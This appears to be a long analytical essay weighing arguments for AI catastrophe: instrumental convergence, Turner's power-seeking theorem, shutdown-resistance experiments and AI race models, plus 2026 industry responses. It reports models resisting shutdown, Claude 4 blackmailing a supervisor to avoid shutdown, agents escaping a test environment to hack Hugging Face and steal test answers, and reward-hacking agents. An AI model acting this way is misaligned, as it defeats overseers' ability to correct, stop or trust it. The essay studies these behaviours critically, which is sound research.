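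Even this prediction is disputed. Bostrom himself listed exceptions, such as an agent that changes its goals so that others will trust it. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Southan, Ward and Semler argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals at all.

### Three claims that need separate support

Bostrom moves from the claim that certain things would be useful to the claim that many agents are likely to pursue them. An argument for catastrophe has to go further. Thorstad separates three claims, which can be called the usefulness claim (power would help with many goals), the pursuit claim (many agents will seek it) and the disempowerment claim (they will seek it until humanity has permanently lost control).

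The usefulness claim is the easiest to support, since an AI that has stopped running can't fetch coffee or prove theorems. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that if "power" means the ability to achieve your ends at no cost, more of it is always useful, and the same is true of free birthday candles. The claim is then true by definition and rules nothing out. If "power" means something specific, such as money or computing capacity, there are exceptions. An AI that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would lose time by getting rich first. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, says that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and criticizes two existing accounts.

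The pursuit claim also depends on the drawbacks of seeking power. Gallow would find a billion dollars useful, but he isn't likely to try to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money, and he might fail. Some people reply that these drawbacks would be tiny for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so they are assuming something about the AI's desires, which the orthogonality thesis was supposed to leave open.

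The disempowerment claim requires an AI whose goals are badly wrong. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it wouldn't disempower humanity as a result. Thorstad thinks an AI would have to give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or value something else so much that it outweighed nearly everything. Researchers have found many smaller failures. In one simulation, an agent that earned rewards when no dry tomatoes were visible put a bucket over its head and stopped watering the tomatoes. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, kept collecting keys and ignored the chests.

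Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems, and that language models understand what people mean. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours for research. The model answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. Its answer shows that it understood the moral problem, so crude misreadings of instructions are less worrying than they once seemed. But the answer is weak evidence about what such a system would do with real power, since developers train chatbots to give answers like this.

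### A theorem about keeping options open

Several researchers have tried to prove mathematically that power-seeking is the normal case. The best-known result is in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which considers an agent that moves between a finite number of states and receives a numerical reward in each. A reward function lists those numbers, and the agent follows whichever plan yields the most reward.

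A simplified version of their main example has a single choice at the start.

| Choice | Where the agent can then stay for good |
|---|---|
| Shut down | Off |
| Go left | Room A |
| Go right | Room B or room C |

Suppose the rewards for the four final states are 0, 1, 2 and 3, in some order, and the agent is patient enough to care only about where it ends up. There are 24 ways to assign them. The top reward is on Off in six of them, on room A in six, and on room B or C in twelve. Going right is therefore best for half of these reward functions, and shutting down is best for a quarter. If the door on the right led to 1,000 rooms, shutting down would be best for about one in a thousand.

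The proof works by swapping rewards. If a reward function makes shutting down best, exchanging the rewards of Off and room B makes going right best. So every reward function that favours shutting down has a partner that favours going right. The reward functions that make room C best also favour going right, so more favour going right than shutting down. The argument works for any four different rewards, and Turner and colleagues extend it to much larger environments. In Pac-Man, for example, where being caught by a ghost ends nearly all later options, they prove that most reward functions make it best for a patient player not to die straight away, even though most of these functions look nothing like the game's real scoring.

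They also define power as an agent's average ability to achieve different goals:

POWER(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *s* is the agent's present state, *R*(*s*) is the reward there, and *V*(*s*) is the most reward the agent could collect from now on. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to each step compared with the step before, and E means the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent can't change where it already is, and the fraction in front converts a total into an average per step. If each state's reward is independently and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the Off state has a power of 1/2. If the agent can stay in a room or move freely between it and one other, the room has a power of 2/3, which is the average of the larger of two such rewards. If the agent can move freely among nine rooms, each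 has a power of 9/10.

The theorem assumes that the agent always chooses the best plan and always knows which state it is in. Turner and colleagues concede that trained systems rarely behave optimally and that agents lack some information in most real tasks, though they expect the main conclusions to carry over. "Most" reward functions means most rearrangements of the rewards, counted equally. They acknowledge that developers usually try to specify good rewards, which makes some rearrangements likelier than others. They "make no claims about when" large-scale power-seeking could become plausible, and they only conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others.

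### Thorstad's objections to the theorem

Thorstad objects that counting rearrangements is a poor guide to behaviour. Suppose we replace the Off state with "Dreamland", an inescapable network of 1,000 harmless states in which the agent counts sheep. If there are also three ordinary rooms, the top reward falls in Dreamland for 1,000 out of every 1,003 rearrangements. By the same reasoning as before, most agents should choose to go there.

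If that is right, developers could make AI safe by offering it Dreamland. If it is wrong, because any sensible agent would see that counting sheep in a thousand ways is no better than being switched off, then we can't infer what agents will want from the number of states. This seems a strong objection to using the theorem as a forecast. The theorem is still true, but it describes a population of goals that nobody has reason to expect training to produce.

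Thorstad makes the same point using himself as an example. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he places on those two options would make him a robber, and the more crimes we add to his options, the more rearrangements of his values would favour crime. This doesn't make him likely to commit a crime, because his upbringing did not assign his values at random. AI training doesn't assign values at random either, though it is less well understood than upbringing. The theorem therefore cannot replace evidence about which goals training produces.

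Finally, he objects that the theorem is about the wrong behaviour. It concerns avoiding shutdown, which would make a dangerous AI harder to stop but isn't the same as wanting to disempower humanity. For example, an agent could keep its options open in order to save whales.

One can defend the usefulness claim without counting rearrangements, because most tasks that people want done, from running a shop to designing a drug, stay unfinished if the agent doing them stops halfway. But this supports only a modest interest in staying switched on until the task is done.

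### What an agent with random desires would do

For the sake of argument, Gallow accepts the advocates' least favourable assumption for safety, that a superintelligence's desires are random. He finds that such an agent would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that give it more options later.

Gallow's example of the last bias, towards having further choices, is a game with a different prize each day. The agent can take the day's prize, which ends the game, or wait. If there are ten prizes and the agent's tastes are random, the first has a one in ten chance of being its favourite, so it will wait with a probability of 90%. But this bias doesn't always favour survival. In another of Gallow's games, the agent can accept a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it lives, face the same decision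 again. Other things being equal, the bias favours playing roulette.

Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". If you ask people for a number between one and a billion, they are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either. Similarly, a random superintelligence might be more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, but still be unlikely to exterminate humanity. He concludes that the biases support Bostrom's fears only weakly, and that people should study what AI systems actually want.

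Gallow proves that, in a single decision, random desires are as likely to favour one act over another as the reverse. The same holds for complete plans if the agent can commit itself to one. But this doesn't rule out a tendency towards particular first steps, because different plans can begin the same way. If 100 plans are each equally likely to be the best, and 90 of them begin with earning money, the agent has a 90% chance of starting by earning money, even though any two plans are evenly matched. Whether the real world is like this depends on how many worthwhile projects need money, computers or influence, which people can investigate.

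In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds more truth in the thesis but also a limit to its use. He treats power as the range of outcomes, and probabilities of those outcomes, that an agent could bring about. If one option leaves open everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If the option expands that range in every direction, as a large sum of money might, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

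Few real choices are this simple. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and an agent must choose between two abilities. A veto would let it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. A boost would let it make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others, giving that outcome a 25% probability. An agent that dreads one outcome and is content with the other nine should take the veto, which guarantees an outcome it is content with. An agent that wants only one outcome should take the boost, since the veto would give it only an 11% chance of getting that outcome. Neither ability is more powerful for every agent. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and also predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose.

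This difficulty fades as an agent approaches absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with that ability would need neither a veto nor a boost. Tarsney therefore concludes that the thesis predicts most about agents with a good chance of near-total control. It might predict rather little in a world with many strong rivals, where seeking power is risky and rules out a quiet life.

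### Why weaker systems are a poor test

If Tarsney is right, the thesis makes its clearest predictions about systems that nobody has built yet. To see why, suppose an agent's satisfaction ranges from 0, where it achieves nothing, to 1, where it achieves everything it wants. If it can expect 0.6 by cooperating with people, and an attempt to seize control would bring 1 if it worked and 0 if it failed, the attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 60%. If the agent can expect 0.95 by cooperating, the chance of success must be above 95%.

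Today's systems presumably have almost no chance of taking control of the world, so agents of both kinds would not try, and neither would an agent that sincerely cared about people. The fact that present systems haven't tried is therefore almost no evidence for or against the disempowerment claim (the likelihood ratio is close to 1). This is true even if no system is deliberately concealing its aims, as it would before a treacherous turn.

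The same reasoning limits what advocates can conclude when an AI behaves badly. A weak AI that makes a hopeless attempt to gain power isn't choosing the best means to its ends, so its behaviour doesn't confirm that clever agents will seek power. The AI may be confused or copying a story. Its behaviour does show that it lacks the scruples Thorstad relies on, which matters for what a stronger version might do.

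But advocates cannot exempt every present system from testing. The calculation predicts that power-seeking should become more common as its chance of success rises, and researchers can vary that chance in a simulated company or a strategy game, where a model could gain total control. A model that mostly cooperates when the chance is 10% should often act against its partners when it is 90%, unless its goals are already almost fully met. If a wide range of capable models showed no such change, the pursuit claim would lose support. One problem with the experiment is that a model may reasonably assume its actions in a game harm no one, or may recognise that it is being tested.

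Tarsney's result also means that a forecast of catastrophe depends partly on the world around the AI. The thesis is most predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining control, and if many comparable systems keep each other in check, none may ever have that chance. One agent's power also need not come at another's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering pizza who would each accept any topping another suggested, so each has absolute power over the order. They can't all have that power once they want different things and won't give way.

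### Does training make power-seeking more common?

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, October 2026) looked for instrumental reasoning at successive points in one model's training. The model was OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small language model with seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Its developers had released copies saved during training, called checkpoints, and the researchers compared 16 of them.

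The model first learned to imitate example answers, then to prefer some answers over others. The next stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards the model when an automatic check, such as running its code, confirms its answer. Alparslan and colleagues thought convergent behaviour was likely to appear at this stage because it was the first to optimise the model's behaviour directly against an objective.

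Each version received the same 76 tasks from the InstrumentalEval test. The tasks cover evading shutdown, hacking, self-replication, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned and deceiving people. GPT-4o then judged whether each response contained reasoning of this kind.

| Version of the model | Responses with instrumental reasoning |
|---|---|
| After imitating examples | 25.0% |
| After learning preferences | 38.2% |
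| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 1,375 | 17.1% |
| Final version | 11.8% |

The number of such responses rose from 19 to 35, then fell to 9. If the later training had made no difference, a drop as large as the one from the first version to the last would happen by chance only about 1% to 3% of the time. More than half of the early rise came before reinforcement learning began. A larger model in the same family (32 billion parameters) fell from 35.5% after imitation to 22.4% at the end, though Alparslan and colleagues call that result preliminary.

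They also checked whether the tasks' wording could explain the pattern, since 41 of the 76 prompts described the behaviour in openly harmful terms. Wording accounted for about 15% of the variation in scores, and removing a pattern associated with the wording left the overall fall unchanged.

The judging is a more serious weakness. A second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on an average of 69% of responses, with 55% agreement at the peak and 88% for the final version. A judge that never found any instrumental reasoning would have agreed with GPT-4o almost as often (68%, 54% and 88%), so the second judge gives the rise and fall hardly any independent support. Using a cut-off score also makes the fall look steeper, because GPT-4o's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.30 after imitation to 0.22 at the end. The researchers also stopped every response at 1,024 tokens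 (word fragments). If the later versions reasoned at greater length, some of their responses may have ended before reaching a plan.

Taken at face value, the study contradicts the simple view that more optimisation always means more power-seeking, but it is much weaker evidence against Bostrom's thesis. A model that earns rewards for correct sums gains nothing by copying itself or escaping shutdown, so the thesis gives no strong reason to expect those behaviours to grow. The test also measured what the model wrote in response to a scenario, not what it did when it had a goal and the means to seize power.

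### Do leading models resist shutdown?

Experiments on stronger models come closer to this. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues that he considers the most comprehensive so far. The researchers asked 13 leading models to solve a series of mathematics problems, using a command to request each one. Partway through, the models learned that the next request would start a program to shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

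The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. These rates alone are weak evidence of self-preservation, because the models had a task to finish and no instruction to let the shutdown interrupt it. When the researchers told them to comply, resistance fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time under a clearer instruction to allow the shutdown even if it interfered with the task. Its resistance fell to 2% only when the instruction took priority over all others.

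These figures partly fit the pursuit claim, since the most capable models resisted shutdown most often at first, and staying on was a means to finishing the work. But convergence is supposed to produce similar behaviour in very different agents, and after a plain instruction the problem was largely confined to one model. Differences in how companies train their models explain that better than a tendency common to capable agents does. A follower of Omohundro could answer that the instruction counteracted the drive, but a drive that one sentence can remove from most models is not much of an obstacle to control.

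Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, then tested whether the remaining resistance was confusion. As Thorstad recounts, they told three leading models that they could let the shutdown happen by continuing to request problems. Resistance disappeared completely. It also disappeared when the models were told that they were being shut down so that they could be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. A model that valued its own survival should have resisted more after being told this. A model that cared only about getting the problems solved might not have resisted, since its replacement could solve them. The result therefore counts strongly against a survival instinct but only moderately against instrumental reasoning.

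In the test of Claude 4, the model learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at five o'clock and was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. This blackmail may be better evidence for instrumental convergence, because it was a harmful means to a recognisable instrumental end. But if the model was acting out a science fiction story, as Kutasov and colleagues suspect, it might have made the same threat even when survival was no use for its goal.

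A model that is role-playing a blackmailer can still do real harm if it has access to real email. But the cause of the behaviour affects what we should expect to see. If the model is imitating stories in its training data, the behaviour should vary with how closely a situation resembles a story, and better training data should reduce it. Means-end reasoning should instead produce behaviour that persists in dull, unfamiliar settings and increases as models get better at planning.

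Thorstad adds that no model in the shutdown experiment was about to cause significant harm, let alone a catastrophe, and that one study of one task can't support a general conclusion. The models tested were also much less capable than the best models of late 2026. Overall, the experiments are decent evidence that models can resist shutdown when their instructions conflict, but weak evidence that they have a goal of avoiding shutdown.

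### What each claim permits and forbids

Each of the three claims is about what "many" goals or agents have in common, so no single result would strictly contradict any of them. But each claim makes some patterns of results unlikely enough that observing them would be evidence against it.

| Claim | Results it permits | Results that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Power would help with many goals | Some goals for which extra power is useless | Agents with many different goals do no better when they have more money, time or computing power |
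| Many agents will pursue power | Agents that leave power alone when it is costly, or because of their training | Capable agents seek power no more often when it becomes more useful to them, or just as often when it is useless |
| They will pursue it until humanity has lost control | Good behaviour by every system too weak to succeed | Capable agents regularly give up large gains in power to avoid harming people, even when they have no sign that anyone is watching |

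The usefulness claim would almost certainly pass a test, because an AI agent with a larger budget can usually get more done, whatever the job. That result should not change anyone's mind about the danger, since Thorstad and Gallow would expect it too.

A fair test of the pursuit claim would use a pair of situations that differ only in whether power helps. In one, a model might need to keep running to finish a project, while in the other a colleague will finish it equally well. If the model resists shutdown as a means to finishing the project, it should resist mostly in the first situation. If it is role-playing, it should resist about as much in both. If it is confused, clearer instructions should remove the resistance in both. The test should also include models without safety training. Otherwise, defenders of the claim could use the phrase "unless explicitly counteracted" to explain away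 any failed prediction.

The disempowerment claim is consistent with nearly everything observed so far, including both the blackmail and the obedience. Researchers could test it more easily if they varied the harm as well as the gain, for example by offering a model increasing control over a simulated economy at the price of increasing harm to the people in it. If Thorstad is right that a decent understanding of morality restrains capable agents, power-seeking should fall sharply as the harm increases. If the advocates are right, a large enough gain in power should usually outweigh the harm, and more capable models should be better at recognising when it does. An advocate who expects neither pattern in present models should say how good an AI's chance of success would have to be before either appeared.

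## Does competitive pressure make predictions that could fail?

If someone states exactly what the argument from competitive pressure predicts, it should be easier to test than instrumental convergence, because people have watched companies compete for centuries.

Suppose two AI developers each choose between taking care and cutting safety to move faster. The table gives the first developer's payoffs, in invented units, for two games.

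| First developer | Rival | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes care | Takes care | 3 | 3 |
| Cuts safety | Takes care | 4 | 2 |
| Takes care | Cuts safety | 0 | 0 |
| Cuts safety | Cuts safety | 1 | 1 |

In both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game, a developer whose rival cuts safety does better by cutting it too, though both developers would be better off if neither did. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer gains by cutting safety even if its rival is careful, so a promise to be careful is worth little unless someone enforces it. In the assurance game, a developer would rather be careful as long as it can trust its rival to be.

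Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, as many people do. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, disputes that label. The label affects what we should expect. Developers who can check on each other should keep an informal agreement if the race is an assurance game, but break it if the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who says only that competition makes developers careless has not predicted either outcome, or said how careless developers will become.

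### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model to quantify the danger. *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

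A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* "enmity", but it is also the value of winning, because it is the difference between how much a team values its own success and a rival's. At *e* = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The simplest version assumes that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, so it gains ε*se*/*μ*. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

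*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. At that point no team can do better by changing its safety alone, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. The probability of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* = 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

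| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

The race is safer when teams have less enmity and less information. When every team knows all the capabilities, the most capable team always wins, and it chooses a safety level of *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the second team and *e* is the level of enmity. The leader takes more precautions as its lead grows, until it is far enough ahead to take all of them.

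Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower it when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only the weaker teams cut safety, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others. With *μ* = 6 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the probability of disaster from about 2% to 0.5%.

The risk of disaster in the model can be anything from zero to nearly 100%, depending on the numbers used, so the model doesn't predict that a race must end in disaster. The risk approaches 100% when capability hardly matters, because a team can then win only by dropping precautions. In the version where no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the risk falls to zero when capability matters enough compared with the number of teams and the value of winning.

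The model also assumes that an AI built without precautions always causes a disaster. If it did so only one time in ten, the two teams in the first cell of the table would take no precautions, because the small gain in safety would not be worth a lower chance of winning. The risk would rise from zero to 10%, the maximum possible.

The model also does not include time. It has only one race, and the danger is over once somebody wins. If developers instead ran a new race for every generation of AI, with a 10% risk each time, the probability of at least one disaster in ten races would be 65%. Even then, disaster would eventually be certain only if the races continued and their risks did not shrink too fast, and competition alone does not guarantee either condition.

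*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a newer model that has similar results on competition. Firms in the model divide limited resources between speed and safety, and splitting the same resources among more firms shifts them towards speed. Above a certain number of firms, each keeps racing even though it expects to lose more than it gains from building the AI. Dziuda's explanation, given in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, is that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up the race, but it makes a catastrophe less likely when there are few firms and more likely when there are many.

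These models make predictions that could fail. They predict that developers will take more care when they are well ahead, when they have fewer close rivals and when being first is worth less. If safety turned out to be unrelated to all three, that would seriously weaken the argument.

### An experiment with a simplified race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited participants online and matched them in pairs, and each person played a company. In every round, each player chose either a safe move, which took them forward one step, or an unsafe move, which took them forward one and a half. Unsafe moves also paid more immediately. If both players chose unsafe, they earned 2 units each in that round, compared with 1 unit each if both chose safe.

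The race lasted nine rounds on average, but players didn't know in advance when it would end. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize. However, a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had made unsafe moves in three of nine rounds had a 20% chance of a setback.

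Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data: that players would be more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict how often they chose the unsafe move. The data supported neither. The rate of unsafe moves was almost identical at 60% and 90%. (The researchers added the 10% version later.) One reason may be that occasional unsafe play carried little risk in either version. A single unsafe move was enough to beat a rival who always played safe, and over nine rounds it brought a 7% chance of a setback in the 60% version and 10% in the 90% version.

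The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 moves by 338 participants. The clearest was that players copied their rivals. When the race was level and a player had just made a safe move, the odds that their next move would be unsafe were nearly twice as high if the rival had just made an unsafe move. Players who made an unsafe move in the first round also tended to do so later.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives people to take risks, is weaker. Among players who had just made a safe move against a safe rival, those who were further behind were more likely to switch to unsafe, but this result was barely statistically significant in one analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.11). Among those who had just made an unsafe move, the pattern disappeared or reversed. Fernández Domingos and Han found all these patterns after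 their main predictions had failed, so someone should test the patterns again on new players.

The experiment also can't show that competition causes carelessness, because every participant had a rival. Testing this would require comparing them with people who developed the same technology without a rival. A setback hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas the worry about AI is that a developer's risks fall mostly on everyone else.

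These players are very different from a company with a board, lawyers, investors and worried employees. The copying is probably the most useful result for firms. It suggests that one developer's carelessness could spread to others even if none of them likes taking risks, and that care could spread in the same way.

### Anthropic changes its policy

If competitive pressure is strong, a developer's safety practices should depend heavily on what its rivals do. If it is weak, those practices should depend mainly on how dangerous the developer thinks its own models are, and on what customers demand and the law requires.

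Anthropic provided a test of this in February 2026, when it released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The original 2023 policy required safeguards for each level of AI capability and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place in time. Version 3.0 dropped that unilateral commitment. It separates the precautions Anthropic plans to take whatever others do from a more ambitious set that it recommends for the whole industry. It also changed many of the company's more detailed safety plans from firm commitments to public goals, on which Anthropic will grade its own progress.

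In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, it could not tell clearly from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but this didn't prove that they would help someone make a weapon, and a longer laboratory trial was still inconclusive by the time more powerful models had arrived. Second, governments had become less interested in regulating AI. Third, one company might be unable to provide some of the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that security against the most capable state hackers is not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

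None of these reasons is that a rival might get ahead, but Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors were racing ahead. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, had read a draft of the policy. He told Time that Anthropic was moving into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with AI's capabilities. He also worried that without fixed thresholds, danger might grow gradually with no single moment that set off an alarm.

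If competitive pressure were weak, Anthropic might still have rewritten the policy, because vague tests and impossible safeguards would be problems even for a company with no rivals. But it would have had less reason to separate what it would do alone from what it would do if everyone did the same. The argument predicts both that separation and Kaplan's explanation, so the change seems to be moderate evidence for it.

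The policy's earlier history is evidence on the other side. Within months of its first version, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks, as Anthropic had hoped they would in a "race to the top", where rivals copy each other's precautions. Anthropic also reports that its May 2025 safeguards against chemical and biological weapons came at a reasonable cost. Competition had not pushed these companies to the least safety they could get away with. Anthropic's explanation, that later safeguards may be much more expensive, is plausible, but it also means that the hardest test of the argument is still to come.

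### The calls to slow down together

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wanted a slowdown to be possible later, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. They said no company could do so alone because of "intense competitive pressure".

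The statement followed a security breach at OpenAI. Its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test they were taking. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on September 12, gave the breach as one of two reasons to slow down. The other was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all backed Amodei within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

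These calls are consistent with the argument, even though it says that companies in a race speed up. A company that feels forced to race has every reason to ask for rules that bind its rivals too. Without that pressure, it could simply slow down if it thought its work was moving too fast. Bueno de Mesquita makes the same point about his model in the University of Chicago article, saying that firms may support regulation because it frees them from having to give up safety to keep pace.

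Critics offer a less flattering explanation. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plans "regulatory capture", meaning that a company uses regulation to protect itself from competitors. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote his complaint that audits and risk assessments are fixed costs, which big companies can absorb but makers of small custom models cannot. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that when Amodei proposed slowing the race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), another critic says technology companies have long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite.

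Both explanations predict that leading companies will call for regulation, so the calls hardly help us choose between them. We can learn more from what companies do before any law forces them to act. In September, Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down voluntarily, and said that if they didn't, people would know the calls were only a bid for regulatory capture.

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he said no specific incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had first sold shares to the public eleven days earlier. It was also moving more than 100 staff to safety work, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). The delay and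 the staff moves are hard to explain if Anthropic wanted only to burden its rivals, although a company may also gain customers by appearing careful.

The delay is also evidence against the strongest form of the competitive argument, which says that no developer can risk slowing down alone. Altman's statement that OpenAI paused its own model training after the Hugging Face breach is further evidence against it. Weaker forms of the argument are consistent with both, because the pauses were short or followed a scare. Anthropic was also the leader, and in the model by Armstrong and colleagues a leader can trade its lead for safety. Amodei similarly writes that democracies will lose their lead over authoritarian states, above all China, if they slow down by more than that lead.

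A smaller detail fits the argument better. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reports that Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones. Amodei suggests that the law should make companies wait 60 to 90 days. If rivals made no difference to Anthropic, it could adopt the longer wait by itself. The gap between the wait it will adopt alone and the wait it would accept if every company had to do the same is a rough measure of the pressure it feels. Some of that gap may come from Amodei asking for more than he expects to get.

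The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on September 29, but VandeHei and Allen found no new laws or real enforcement by early December. Competitive pressure would predict this failure to reach a binding agreement, but so would ordinary politics, since eleven weeks is a short time to pass a law. Opinion in the industry is also divided. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed the July statement, the company's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival companies' discussion of AI was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

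The events of 2026 are fairly good evidence that rivals affect how much a developer will give up for safety, but poor evidence that competition will drive safety to a minimum, because companies accepted several disadvantages they could have avoided. People who hold the stronger view could make it testable by saying how long a voluntary delay would prove them wrong. For example, they might predict that no leading developer will stop training its best models for six months while a rival is less than three months behind, unless a law or agreement also stops the rival.

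Another test comes from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, which predicts that if one firm credibly commits to moving more slowly, its competitors will slow down too. Anthropic's delay is probably too short to be much of a test, but a longer one would show whether rivals used the time to be more careful or to catch up.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because people's actions can change the odds. That is a fair objection to treating competitive pressure as a constant hazard. But his own proposals assume that companies' choices depend on their rivals, so it may be hard for any one company to change the odds.

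### The race to the bottom in corporate tax

The argument that countries will compete to cut corporate taxes has the same form, and there has been much longer to test it. Companies can move their investments, or at least their reported profits, to countries with low taxes, so each government gains by setting its rate a little below its neighbours'. The neighbours respond by cutting theirs, and all of them end up with less revenue than if none had cut. People who describe this as a race to the bottom predict that rates will keep falling, perhaps to zero, but they rarely say when.

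For a long time they looked right. Between the early 1980s and 2018, the main rate fell from 52% to 19% in Britain, and the federal rate fell from 46% to 21% in the United States. Across the more than one hundred countries and territories for which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) publishes rates, the average fell from about 28% in 2000 to about 21% in 2021. If that trend had continued in a straight line, the average would have reached zero by the 2080s.

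Instead, the average stopped falling and has stayed near 21%. Britain raised its main rate to 25% in 2023. Some places with the lowest rates also raised them. The United Arab Emirates, which had not taxed the profits of most companies, introduced a 9% rate in 2023, and Bermuda began to tax large multinationals at 15% in 2025. Governments also compete through exemptions and other special treatment, which headline rates leave out. But corporate tax revenue in OECD countries is at least as large a share of national income as it was in 2000.

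Part of the explanation is that governments want revenue as well as a low rate. The more a government has already cut a tax, the less business another cut will attract and the harder it may be to replace the lost revenue. Companies also care about skilled workers, reliable courts and nearby customers, and many can't easily move. Governments did have an incentive to undercut other countries, but other incentives became strong enough to balance it while tax rates were still well above zero.

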